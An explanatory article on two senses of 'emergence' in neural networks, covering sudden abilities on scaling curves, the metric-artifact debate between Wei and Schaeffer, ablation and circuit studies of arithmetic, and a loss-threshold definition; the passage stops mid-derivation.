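# Two Senses of Emergence in Neural Networks: Sudden Abilities with Scale and Behavior from Interacting Parts

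## What "emergence" means when people say it of neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training is the automatic procedure that sets them. Nobody writes the network's abilities into it, so developers find out what it can do by testing it. "Emergence" is a common word for what they find, but researchers use it in two senses. Sometimes they mean that larger networks have an ability that small ones lack. At other times they mean that a single network's behavior comes from its parts working together, and that no one part has it.

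Three-digit addition is one example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model (a network that predicts how a text continues), tested GPT-3 and smaller versions of it on 2,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 999. A few solved examples preceded each question, and an answer counted only if every digit was right, a scoring rule called exact-match accuracy. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable values), got 80.2% right. The next largest, with 13 billion, got less than 10%. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the series as 1%, 8% and 80% at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters.

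Researchers can ask why the largest model has an ability that smaller models lack, or which of its parts produce that ability together. To study the effect of size, they compare several trained models on a graph. Studying the parts requires only one model, but they need some way to interfere with its internal workings.

### Two definitions

*Scale emergence* means that larger models have an ability that smaller models lack and that the smaller models' scores did not predict. It is a relation between separately trained models, and the evidence for it is a scaling curve, which plots task performance against model size or training compute, with one point per trained model. With size on the usual logarithmic axis, a straight line through GPT-3's scores at 6 and 13 billion parameters reaches about 32% at 175 billion, far below the measured 80%. With size on a linear axis, the line through the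 same two points passes 100% at about 105 billion. So whether the smaller models "predicted" a score depends on how someone extrapolated, and two points are a poor basis for any curve.

*Compositional emergence* is behavior of one trained model that depends on several parts interacting and is not the sum of their separate effects. The basic tool here is ablation, which means removing or neutralizing a part of the model to see what changes. For two parts A and B, write c(A) for the number of points the score drops when a researcher removes A, and c(A,B) for the drop when both are gone. The interaction effect is then

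I(A,B) = c(A,B) − c(A) − c(B).

Suppose a model scores 80% on addition and part B works on the output of part A. Removing A, B or both ruins every answer, so the score drops by 80 points in all three cases and the interaction effect is −80. If A and B instead do the same job and either is enough, removing one doesn't lower the score but removing both lowers it by 80 points, so the interaction effect is +80. If the interaction effect is zero, the separate effects of removing A and B add up, and the pair gives no evidence of compositional emergence, however important each part is.

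"Scale emergence" and "compositional emergence" are working labels; most authors write "emergence" for either. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Researchers can observe a jump in a scaling curve without examining the inside of any model on it, and they can find strongly interacting parts in a small network even if no larger network exists for comparison.

### Tokens, loss and scaling laws

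A language model handles text as tokens, which are short chunks: a common word, a piece of a rarer one, a punctuation mark. Models differ in how they cut. In Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, "347" is one token, while Google's Gemma 2 9B takes numbers digit by digit. At every position in a text the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Its per-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token, averaged over the text. For a text of T tokens,

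L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 at that position, and one that gives it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Training changes the parameters in many small steps to lower the loss. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, and it grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text.

Loss falls with scale in a regular way. A scaling law is a formula fitted to this trend, usually a power law such as L(N) = L₀ + aN^(−b), where N is the number of parameters and researchers fit L₀, a and b to models they have already trained. If b were 0.1, ten times the parameters would cut the part of the loss above L₀ by about a fifth. Researchers fit similar formulas for data and compute.

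As language models get larger, their answers to a particular question can change in distinct stages even while the loss improves smoothly. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that the loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with model size, both for arithmetic and for a simple question about who the first and second presidents of the United States were. Tiny models gave the correct names hardly any probability. Larger models gave most of the probability to George Washington for both presidents, and only still larger models got both right.

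### Heads, features and circuits

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier token positions to the current one, and a block of neurons (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which computes with the information at that position. In "347 + 231 =", information about both numbers has to reach the position after the equals sign before neurons there can compute the sum.

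A network's activations are the values its units take on a given input. A feature is a direction or a unit in those activations that represents a recognizable property of the input, such as the two numbers in a sum ending in 7 and 1. Features can be hard to find even when the network plainly has the information. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that can only detect a direction, to read the first digit of a model's answer to a three-digit sum from its activations. The probes had low accuracy at every layer, even though the model was about to produce that digit.

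A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for the circuits that add in Llama 3 8B. They first ranked MLP neurons by how well each one's activation separated sums with different digits in a given column. A neuron that responds similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 is a candidate for the units column, because all three sums contain 7 + 1 there. This gave them one group of neurons each for units, tens and hundreds. They then tested the groups by replacing their activations with those from another sum. While the model worked on 347 + 231, they replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512. The model's answer changed from 578 to 573, which keeps the original hundreds and tens digits but takes its units digit from 773, the answer to the other sum.

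The transplant shows that the groups have a causal role, which a correlation between neurons and digits could not show, but the groups may not be the whole mechanism. At the best settings for addition, the swap turned the answer into the intended mixture in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. Together, the groups included about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer.

It is also unclear whether this counts as compositional emergence. Swapping the units group left the other digits mostly unchanged, so the columns interact little. But Baeumel and colleagues had chosen sums in which no column carries a 1 into the next, so the units never had to affect the tens. In sums without carries, any interaction would have to be within a column, among the many neurons that together produce one digit. Finding a circuit is a first step, but the interaction effect still has to be measured.

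### Three ways to be sudden

"Sudden" only means something relative to a horizontal axis, and writers on emergence use three.

When ability is plotted against model scale, each point is a different trained model. The plot showing GPT-3's jump in addition accuracy has no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so "sudden" here means only that the jump happened somewhere within a thirteenfold increase in size.

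Researchers can also look for emergence across training steps, by testing one model repeatedly during a single run. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes the best-known example, which Power and colleagues named "grokking" in 2021. They trained networks on small mathematical datasets. After 1,000 steps, a network got every training example right but almost no new ones. Its score on new examples rose sharply only after around 100,000 steps and was near perfect by a million, with no change in the number of parameters.

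The public sees progress along the axis of calendar time, with one data point per release. *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2021) estimates that a new capability takes between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous. That pace depends on budgets and release decisions as well as on the networks, and a long gap between two releases can make steady progress look like a leap. The essay also cites GPT-3's arithmetic, which is about model size, and grokking, which is about training steps, so it uses the same word for changes along all three axes.

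Results on addition show why model size should be considered separately from the other axes of scale. Llama 3 8B got every sum right in a dataset built by Baeumel and colleagues, whereas a GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters had scored 8% on addition four years earlier. The sums in the newer dataset were easier because none required carrying, but size cannot explain why the smaller model did far better. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, point out that developers have usually scaled parameters and training data together and have put growing effort into data quality. "Absent in smaller models" is therefore a claim about a family of models trained in a similar way, and does not establish a minimum size for addition.

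### From "More Is Different" to "more scale"

Both uses of the word are connected to "More Is Different", an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson published in *Science* in August 1972. Anderson was arguing against colleagues who thought that only the search for basic laws was fundamental research. He accepted that everything obeys those laws but denied that anyone could start from them and reconstruct the world, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear" (quoted in *Fifty years of 'More is different'*, 2022). Chemistry needs concepts that particle physics does not supply, and biology needs concepts that chemistry does not.

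His simplest example is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid of one nitrogen and three hydrogen atoms. A quantum effect turns it inside out some 30 billion times a second, so its true stationary state is a symmetrical mixture of both shapes. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and inverts at a tenth of the rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never inverts, and chemists have to treat it as left- or right-handed even though the underlying laws are the same for both. In this argument, "more is different" means that a single object with more matter in it can require a different description.

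The 1972 essay does not contain the word "emergent". Anderson (1991) uses it when looking back on the essay in *Is Complexity Physics?*, and explains it as an old philosophical term for properties "that do not preexist in a system or substrate". Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace the idea in neural network research to John Hopfield, who proposed in 1982 that computational abilities such as memory could be collective properties of many simple neurons. This is emergence in the parts-and-whole sense, applied to a network of fixed size.

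The usage shifted in 2021, when Steinhardt objected to a definition in a report on large pretrained models by Bommasani and colleagues. The report defined emergence as behavior that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", which Steinhardt thought better described self-organizing systems. Citing "More Is Different", he used emergence to mean a qualitative change in behavior that comes from varying a quantitative parameter, as when ice melts. In January 2022 he narrowed this to "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale" and reserved the term "phase transition" for sharp changes.

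The examples in Steinhardt's 2022 essay show the meaning of emergence shifting. Water fits Anderson's sense, because single molecules are not wet and wetness comes from forces among many of them. Another example is traffic, where 10,000 cars might cross a stretch of highway in 15 minutes while 20,000 take more than an hour. But Steinhardt also includes computer storage, whose price fell from over $100,000 a gigabyte in 1981 to about $9,000 in 1990, making it practical to learn from data. Cheap disks are not parts of a whole that has a property they lack. Here "more" means more of any resource, and the essay compares earlier systems with later ones, whereas Anderson compared one system with its own components.

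The new reading has some basis in Anderson, who did write about properties that change as molecules get bigger and about sharp phase transitions in very large systems, and who closed with Marx's remark that quantitative differences become qualitative ones. But it leaves out the question of levels. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Jason Wei and colleagues then built on Steinhardt's wording in the 2022 paper that made "emergent abilities" a standard phrase. Physicists who kept to the older meaning use a different criterion. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that runs from physics to computer science, defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property that the individual parts do not. Discontinuity and unpredictability often come up alongside novelty, but in his view nobody has established that either is necessary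 or sufficient for emergence.

### Other meanings in circulation

Rogers and Luccioni found at least four meanings of "emergent properties" in research on language models. One is a property that appears only in larger models, and a stricter version also requires it to appear sharply and unpredictably. Some authors mean only that the model acquired the property from its training data, and could say "learned" instead.

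The remaining entry, an ability that nobody explicitly trained the model for, can be read in two ways. It may mean only that the developers did not know what their data covered, in which case, the critics say, training is a very expensive way to find out what is on the Web. Or it may mean that the data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the ability. The critics know of no evidence that such abilities exist, and of no adequate method for checking. GPT-3's addition shows why checking is difficult. Its developers searched the training data for the 2,000 test sums and found 17, so the model is unlikely to have memorized more than a small fraction of the answers. But they searched for only two ways of writing each sum, and the model could also have learned from any other worked arithmetic in the data.

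Another use of the word goes back to the Bommasani definition, in which a network's internals are emergent because nobody designed them. This is true of every trained network and everything it does, including its failures, so it can't help explain why one model can add numbers and another can't.

Philosophers use "emergence" in several senses of their own. The broad sense is close to compositional emergence. A tornado, for example, depends on the dust and debris in it but behaves like none of them, and one can study tornadoes without particle physics. Rogers and Luccioni accept that language models are emergent in this sense because researchers cannot yet explain what a model encodes from its weights, and they add that the same is true of a small network that sorts reviews into positive and negative. Their reason depends partly on the limits of today's tools, so better tools could remove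 it. Strong emergence is the bolder idea that the whole has properties nobody could derive from the parts, even in principle. It does not apply to language models, because a computer running one works out the output from the parameters and the input by arithmetic alone.

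## Sudden abilities on scaling curves and the metric-artifact argument

By 2022 researchers had seen jumps like GPT-3's on many tasks besides addition. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes three jumps, including the one in addition. The second was in the scores of Gopher, a DeepMind model family, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Every Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the one with 280 billion scored 60%. The third was in a family of Google models that write short programs. The share of programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% to 13% as model size increased from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude.

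The average loss of language models falls predictably with scale, so sudden jumps in ability need explaining. Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting performance on one task to predicting the weather on a single day, which is harder than predicting it for a season. One task is a tiny part of what a language model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss changes slowly. This explains how a jump is possible, but not why or when one happens.

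### The claim of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered dozens of these results as examples of what they called emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a scaling curve, they looked for scores that stay near the level of random guessing up to some scale and then rise well above that level.

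Their curves plot scores against training compute on a logarithmic scale, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). They also plotted scores against parameters and got similar shapes, because developers had mostly increased parameters and compute together. One exception is DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but took about the same compute to train. The number of points per curve also varies. Google's LaMDA has 13 model sizes, GPT-3 has eight, and PaLM, also from Google, has only three, at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

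Much of the evidence came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks assembled by some 450 researchers. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), performance on most tasks improved smoothly and predictably as models grew, but on others scores stayed near zero and then jumped, which the BIG-Bench researchers called "breakthrough" behavior. On one task, which mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. GPT-3's score then rose at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP (13 billion parameters), and LaMDA's at about 10^23 FLOP (68 billion parameters).

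These thresholds mark the scale at which a score starts to rise, and a model at that scale may still be far from useful for the task. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, but the model of that size got only 8% of such sums right.

Their most striking case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one solved example, neither GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters nor the largest Chinchilla did better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But PaLM, which had the same general architecture as GPT-3, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A reasonable person looking at the curve up to GPT-3 would therefore have wrongly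 concluded that scale didn't help. However, the evidence for this jump comes from a curve with very few models at its upper end.

Wei and colleagues allowed that the scale at which an ability emerges can vary between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. They also described techniques as emergent if they help only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least about 10^23 FLOP.

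Two researchers sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand to see how common the pattern was. *137 emergent abilities of large language models* (Wei, 2022) lists 67 of them as emergent, 25 with GPT-3 or LaMDA and another 42 only with PaLM. No type of task stood out clearly. Arithmetic, which had supplied the most famous early examples, had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, and several simple arithmetic tasks improved smoothly. This is a first hint that the details of a test matter as much as the skill it measures.

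### Their doubts about exact match

Wei and colleagues considered whether the scoring was responsible for the sudden jumps. They warned that exact match on a long answer may "disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", because a model that gets more of the answer right, but not all of it, still scores zero. They checked six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped, and found that the loss on the correct answer had been improving even at model sizes where the score was no better than chance. BIG-Bench's developers had reported the same thing.

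They still thought this was at best an incomplete explanation. Many of the jumps were on classification tasks, where the model picks one option, so there is no long answer in which small gains could add up. A jump in correct final answers also doesn't explain why the intermediate steps of a calculation would suddenly get better. On three tasks with written answers, the jump remained even when they used metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many word sequences an output shares with a reference answer. They also couldn't predict from the improving loss at what scale the score would rise.

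### From smooth loss to a steep curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion about scoring into a mathematical model with testable predictions. It begins with a family of models whose per-token loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

ℓ(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0.

Here ℓ denotes the loss, because L will stand for the length of the answer. Unlike the usual scaling law, this one has no constant term, so the loss can approach zero. That is plausible for sums, which have a single right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law as an illustration, and any smooth decline would work.

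Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability of getting a token right:

p(N) = exp(−ℓ(N)).

Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and counts only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, the probabilities multiply:

Accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L = exp(−L·ℓ(N)).

For a five-token answer, a per-token accuracy p of 0.5 gives an exact-match accuracy of about 0.03. A p of 0.7 gives 0.17, 0.9 gives 0.59, and 0.99 gives 0.95. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds one correct token per answer on average, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9, but the first increase raises exact-match accuracy by 14 percentage points and the second by 42.

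The effect is easier to see with model size included. The table shows a hypothetical model family whose loss halves each time the parameter count quadruples (α = −0.5), again with five-token answers.

| Parameters, relative to the smallest model | Per-token loss | p | Expected wrong tokens out of 5 | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 2.8 | 1.8% |
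| 16 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 13.5% |
| 64 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1,024 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 78% |

The column of wrong tokens is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues call token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the correct answer. This distance is roughly L(1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises, whereas exact match is almost flat at first and then climbs.

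Even so, the accuracy column rises smoothly, and two further things are needed to make it look like a jump. One is a lack of large models to plot. A developer who had trained only the models of relative size 1, 4 and 256 would see scores of 0%, 2% and 61%, not far from GPT-3's 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition.

The other is a test too small to register rare successes. At p = 0.2, the expected accuracy is 0.2^5 = 0.00032, or one right answer in about 3,100 questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, used 2,000 questions for each arithmetic task. A model with p = 0.2 and five-token answers would more often than not get none of them right, the same score as a model that produced random text. If p doubled to 0.4, the expected accuracy would rise 32-fold but only to 1%, which looks like zero on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%. *Forecasting Downstream Performance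 of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a later method for getting around this problem, as having effectively infinite resolution.

### Where the approximation is weak

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of independent token errors is false, but defend it because the resulting curves look like the published ones. How much the assumption matters depends on how errors are spread over the questions. If an answer has five tokens, each correct with probability 0.9, independence gives an accuracy of 0.59. Accuracy is instead 0.9 if all the errors fall in the same tenth of the questions, and 0.5 if no two errors fall in the same answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same formula only as a baseline for the steps of a long task, because dependence between errors can push the true success rate well above or below it.

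When a model samples its answer to one particular sum, the chance that the whole answer is correct is exactly the product of the token probabilities, as long as each is the probability of the correct token given the correct tokens before it. The approximation comes from using one average p for every digit of every sum. In their appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues make what they call "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry" by replacing the average accuracy with the exponential of the average log accuracy.

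The appendix also assumes that the error rate per token is constant, which it calls "empirically false". In GPT-3's published results, if the 80.2% on three-digit sums came from three independent digits, each would have a p of about 0.93. With the same p, GPT-3 should have got about 75% of four-digit sums right, ignoring the occasional extra digit from a carry. It got 25 to 26%. Longer sums have more digits to get wrong, but each digit is also harder. The argument about scale can still hold, because it compares models of different sizes on the same task and only requires p on that task to rise smoothly with size. But p^L is not a reliable way to calculate a score on long problems from a score on short ones.

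L also counts tokens, and a token can contain several digits. In Llama 3 8B, "578" is a single token, so for the sum 347 + 231 the exponent is 1 and exact match equals p. If a family of models that wrote numbers this way showed a jump on three-digit sums, compounding over tokens could not explain it.

### Multiple choice

A single-token answer can still produce a jump if the metric has a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues use this point to address the classification tasks that Wei and colleagues had raised as an objection. BIG-Bench's Multiple Choice Grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option more probability than any other, and 0 if not. Suppose there are two options, and three models of increasing size give the correct one probabilities of 0.40, 0.49 and 0.51. Their grades are 0, 0 and 1. Their Brier scores, which here are the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the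 correct option, are 0.36, 0.26 and 0.24. The probability changed most between the first two models, where the grade stayed the same.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the idea in general form. Let Z_s be a continuous score for a model of scale s on a random question, and τ the threshold that it has to pass. The benchmark then reports

A_s = P(Z_s > τ),

which can change quickly even when the distribution of Z_s changes slowly. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of getting over the hurdle goes from almost nothing to near certainty over a small range of heights.

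The curve is steeper when the questions are more alike. Suppose Z_s follows a normal distribution whose mean rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in scale. If its standard deviation is 0.1, the share of questions above the threshold rises from 2% to 98% as scale increases by a factor of 2.5. If the standard deviation is 1, the same rise requires scale to increase by a factor of 10,000. So a benchmark of very similar questions is likely to show a jump, and one with a wide range of difficulty a gentle slope, even if the models improve at the same rate on both.

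The partial-credit metrics that Wei and colleagues tried are also imperfect tests. BLEU takes the geometric mean of four scores, for matching sequences of one, two, three and four words, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. In the standard implementation, a correct three-word answer scores 0 because it contains no four-word sequence. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both BLEU and a version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 0.05 to 0.1. This weakens the evidence that the jumps survived partial credit, but it doesn't cover BLEURT, another metric on which Wei and colleagues still saw them.

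### Three tests

The first test used four models from the GPT-3 family that OpenAI offered publicly in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues had them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, each after two solved examples. They scored the same outputs by exact match and by token edit distance. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size, while token edit distance improved gradually. Since the outputs were identical, the difference between the curves can only come from the scoring.

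This comparison shares a weakness with the original claim. There are only four models, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A line through four points may look smooth regardless of what happens at sizes between those two.

The other predictions in the first test were riskier. If the small models had no ability to add or multiply, asking them more questions would have left their scores at chance. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test data and found that every model scored above chance on both tasks. They also found that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answer got longer, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas p^L and L(1 − p) predict. These results are better evidence than the smooth-looking curves because they bear on the mechanism as well as the shape of the result.

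Their second test used BIG-Bench, because other developers did not let outsiders query their models. They reasoned that a real change in a model should be visible on any reasonable metric. To find jumps, they used BIG-Bench's own emergence score, which divides the gap between the highest and lowest results by a typical step between neighboring model sizes (the square root of the median squared step). The score is negative if the best result comes from a smaller model than the worst. If five models, from smallest to largest, score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, the emergence score is 80/20 = 4. If they score 0, 1, 1, 2 and 80, it is 80/1 = 80.

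At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics for BIG-Bench tasks showed possible emergence. (Stanford's institute for human-centered AI reported 29 metrics, 25 of them without emergence, in its press account. The figures here come from the published paper.) Because a high emergence score only suggests a jump, Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the tasks that Wei had marked by hand as emergent. Those tasks fell under only 4 metrics, and two of these, Multiple Choice Grade and Exact String Match, accounted for more than 92% of them.

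The 92% figure depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most jumps would fall under them whatever caused the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores one task with several metrics, and that the jumps did not appear on the others. They also ran a test that does not depend on how common each metric is. Using LaMDA's public outputs, they took tasks on which its Multiple Choice Grade jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

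They also raise a statistical concern. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, someone looking for jumps has many curves to choose from, and a few could look abrupt by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million. Multiplying their figures gives 88,000, which is still large enough for the concern to apply.

The third test deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where as far as the three researchers knew nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard collection of small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. They defined "reconstruction ability" as the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, and with a suitable cutoff this ability appeared abruptly. They got similar results with transformers that classify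 handwritten characters and with an older type of network that reads handwritten digits, when they counted a success only if the network classified several images in a row correctly.

The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump where the underlying performance improves gradually, and that this effect does not depend on language. They cannot show that the jumps in language models arose in the same way. The evidence for that has to come from the rescoring of GPT-3 and LaMDA, which covers two arithmetic tasks and a selection of multiple-choice tasks.

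### What the argument establishes

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that, for a given task, model family and set of outputs, a researcher can choose a metric that shows an emergent ability or one that doesn't. A jump in exact-match accuracy is therefore weak evidence that anything about the models changed abruptly. The jump may be a metric artifact, meaning that the scoring produces it while the probability of each correct token rises smoothly.

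*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) claims only that some of the emergent abilities reported earlier appear to be mirages. Its limitations section explicitly rejects the conclusion that large language models have none. The preprint had called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but the version published at the NeurIPS conference that year softened this to "possibly responsible for some". The paper also accepts that a scaling law may itself have a break in it, in which case some abilities would really appear abruptly and others would only seem to. That more modest position has held up better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of models, finds that metric choice explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them.

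The argument assumes that the loss changes smoothly with scale, and this has to be checked for each task. Scaling laws describe the average loss over a large body of text, and a single task can depart from that average, as Ganguli and colleagues had pointed out. The assumption held on the two arithmetic tasks.

Wei has disputed how much even a successful rescoring matters. *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* replies that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for partial credit. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but any rule for rewarding it would be arbitrary. Koyejo told Quanta Magazine that one can instead ask how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second and the third. The article adds the example of 100 + 278, for which 376 seems a much more accurate answer than −9.34. Token edit distance does not capture this kind of closeness.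 If every digit is a token, it gives the same score to 579 and 978 as answers to 347 + 231, since each has one wrong digit, although the first is off by 1 and the second by 400.

Some tasks are inherently all-or-nothing. Windows on Theory gives the example of chains of reasoning, where one wrong step can ruin everything after it. The arithmetic is the same as for tokens. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a model completes H steps with probability p^H. It therefore has an even chance of finishing a task of length H = ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. It also warns that real models do not keep a constant accuracy and may correct their own mistakes. An engineer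 who needs a 500-step task done could reasonably call the improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 a new ability.

Wei and Schaeffer are thus partly answering different questions. Exact match is the right way to measure whether a model can be relied on to add, because that depends on getting whole answers right, but it is a poor guide to whether the models themselves changed abruptly. Wei concedes that scores would probably rise smoothly if developers trained models at every size, since nobody expects a model with 1,000,001 parameters to be far better than one with 1,000,000. He still objects that the rise can't be predicted by extending the flat scores of small models. A smoother measure would answer this objection only if people could use it to forecast the score they care about, and Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

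The dispute is entirely about scale emergence. Its evidence is the outputs of models of different sizes and the probabilities they assign to possible answers. Neither Schaeffer and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues ablated any part of a model or looked for a circuit. The exponent in p^L comes from the scoring rule, so it would be the same whether a model looked up each digit in a table or computed the digits with many interacting parts.

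Smooth probabilities don't show that models of different sizes arrive at their answers in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* reports that when models of increasing size were asked for 6 times 4, the loss on the right answer improved smoothly, but the kinds of wrong answers changed. The smallest models gave some probability to small numbers close to those in the question, while somewhat larger models gave some to multiples of 4 and of 6.

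## What stays sudden or unpredictable after the metric is changed

Rescoring made some jumps disappear but left much of the dispute open, because people who call an ability "emergent" may mean any of three things. The ability may be sharp, meaning that most of the improvement happens within a narrow range of scale. It may be unpredictable, meaning that nobody could have forecast the large model's score from the smaller models' scores. Or it may be new in kind, meaning that the large model gets its answers differently, for instance by applying a rule where smaller models guess.

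Each claim can be true without the others. For example, the curve p^L is steep, but it can be calculated if we know how p rises with model size. The kind of wrong answer given to 6 times 4 also changed while the loss improved smoothly.

The threshold for calling a curve sharp is partly a convention. Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo required an emergence score above 100. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have an emergence score of only 8.5, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump. Berti and colleagues also object to the graphs that showed small GPT-3 models doing better than chance at arithmetic, because their accuracy axis was logarithmic. On such an axis, a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as a rise from 1% to 10%.

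### A threshold in training loss

Model size is a poor guide to how much a model has learned, because a small model trained on more or better text can outperform a large one. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted performance against pre-training loss, the average loss per token in the first stage of training, on general text. They trained 31 models with the same architecture and tokenizer on the same mixture of English and Chinese. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested about every 43 billion. The other 28 were smaller or had shorter training.

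On all 12 sets of test questions, two models with the same loss had about the same score, even if one had many times more parameters. On eight of the tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of school-level math problems called GSM8K, and its Chinese translation. On these, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss reached about 2.2, and then scores climbed gradually.

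Du and colleagues checked whether the scoring had produced this threshold. For MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option, which has no cutoff, and the threshold remained. They also used a Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over all the options. This score did improve before the threshold, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average score of 1.5, where lower is better, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Until the loss fell to 2.2, the models scored no better than 0.75, so they were only becoming more evenly uncertain.

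The same may be true of the LaMDA models, whose jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored them with the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that the published scores were divided by the number of options. Giving every option equal probability would then score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16 on the four tasks, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. If so, the smooth curve shows small models learning to spread their probability across the options, and the ability to pick the right answer still appeared only in the largest model. This is an inference from a published graph, but it weakens the best evidence that multiple-choice jumps are artifacts of the metric.

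On the basis of their results, Du and colleagues propose a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They write the score, with guessing set to zero, as

score(L) = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where L is now the pre-training loss, η is the threshold and f rises as L falls. The usual scaling law, L(N) = L₀ + aN^(−b), turns this into a threshold for the number of parameters, provided the amount of training text is fixed:

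N* = (a / (η − L₀))^(1/b).

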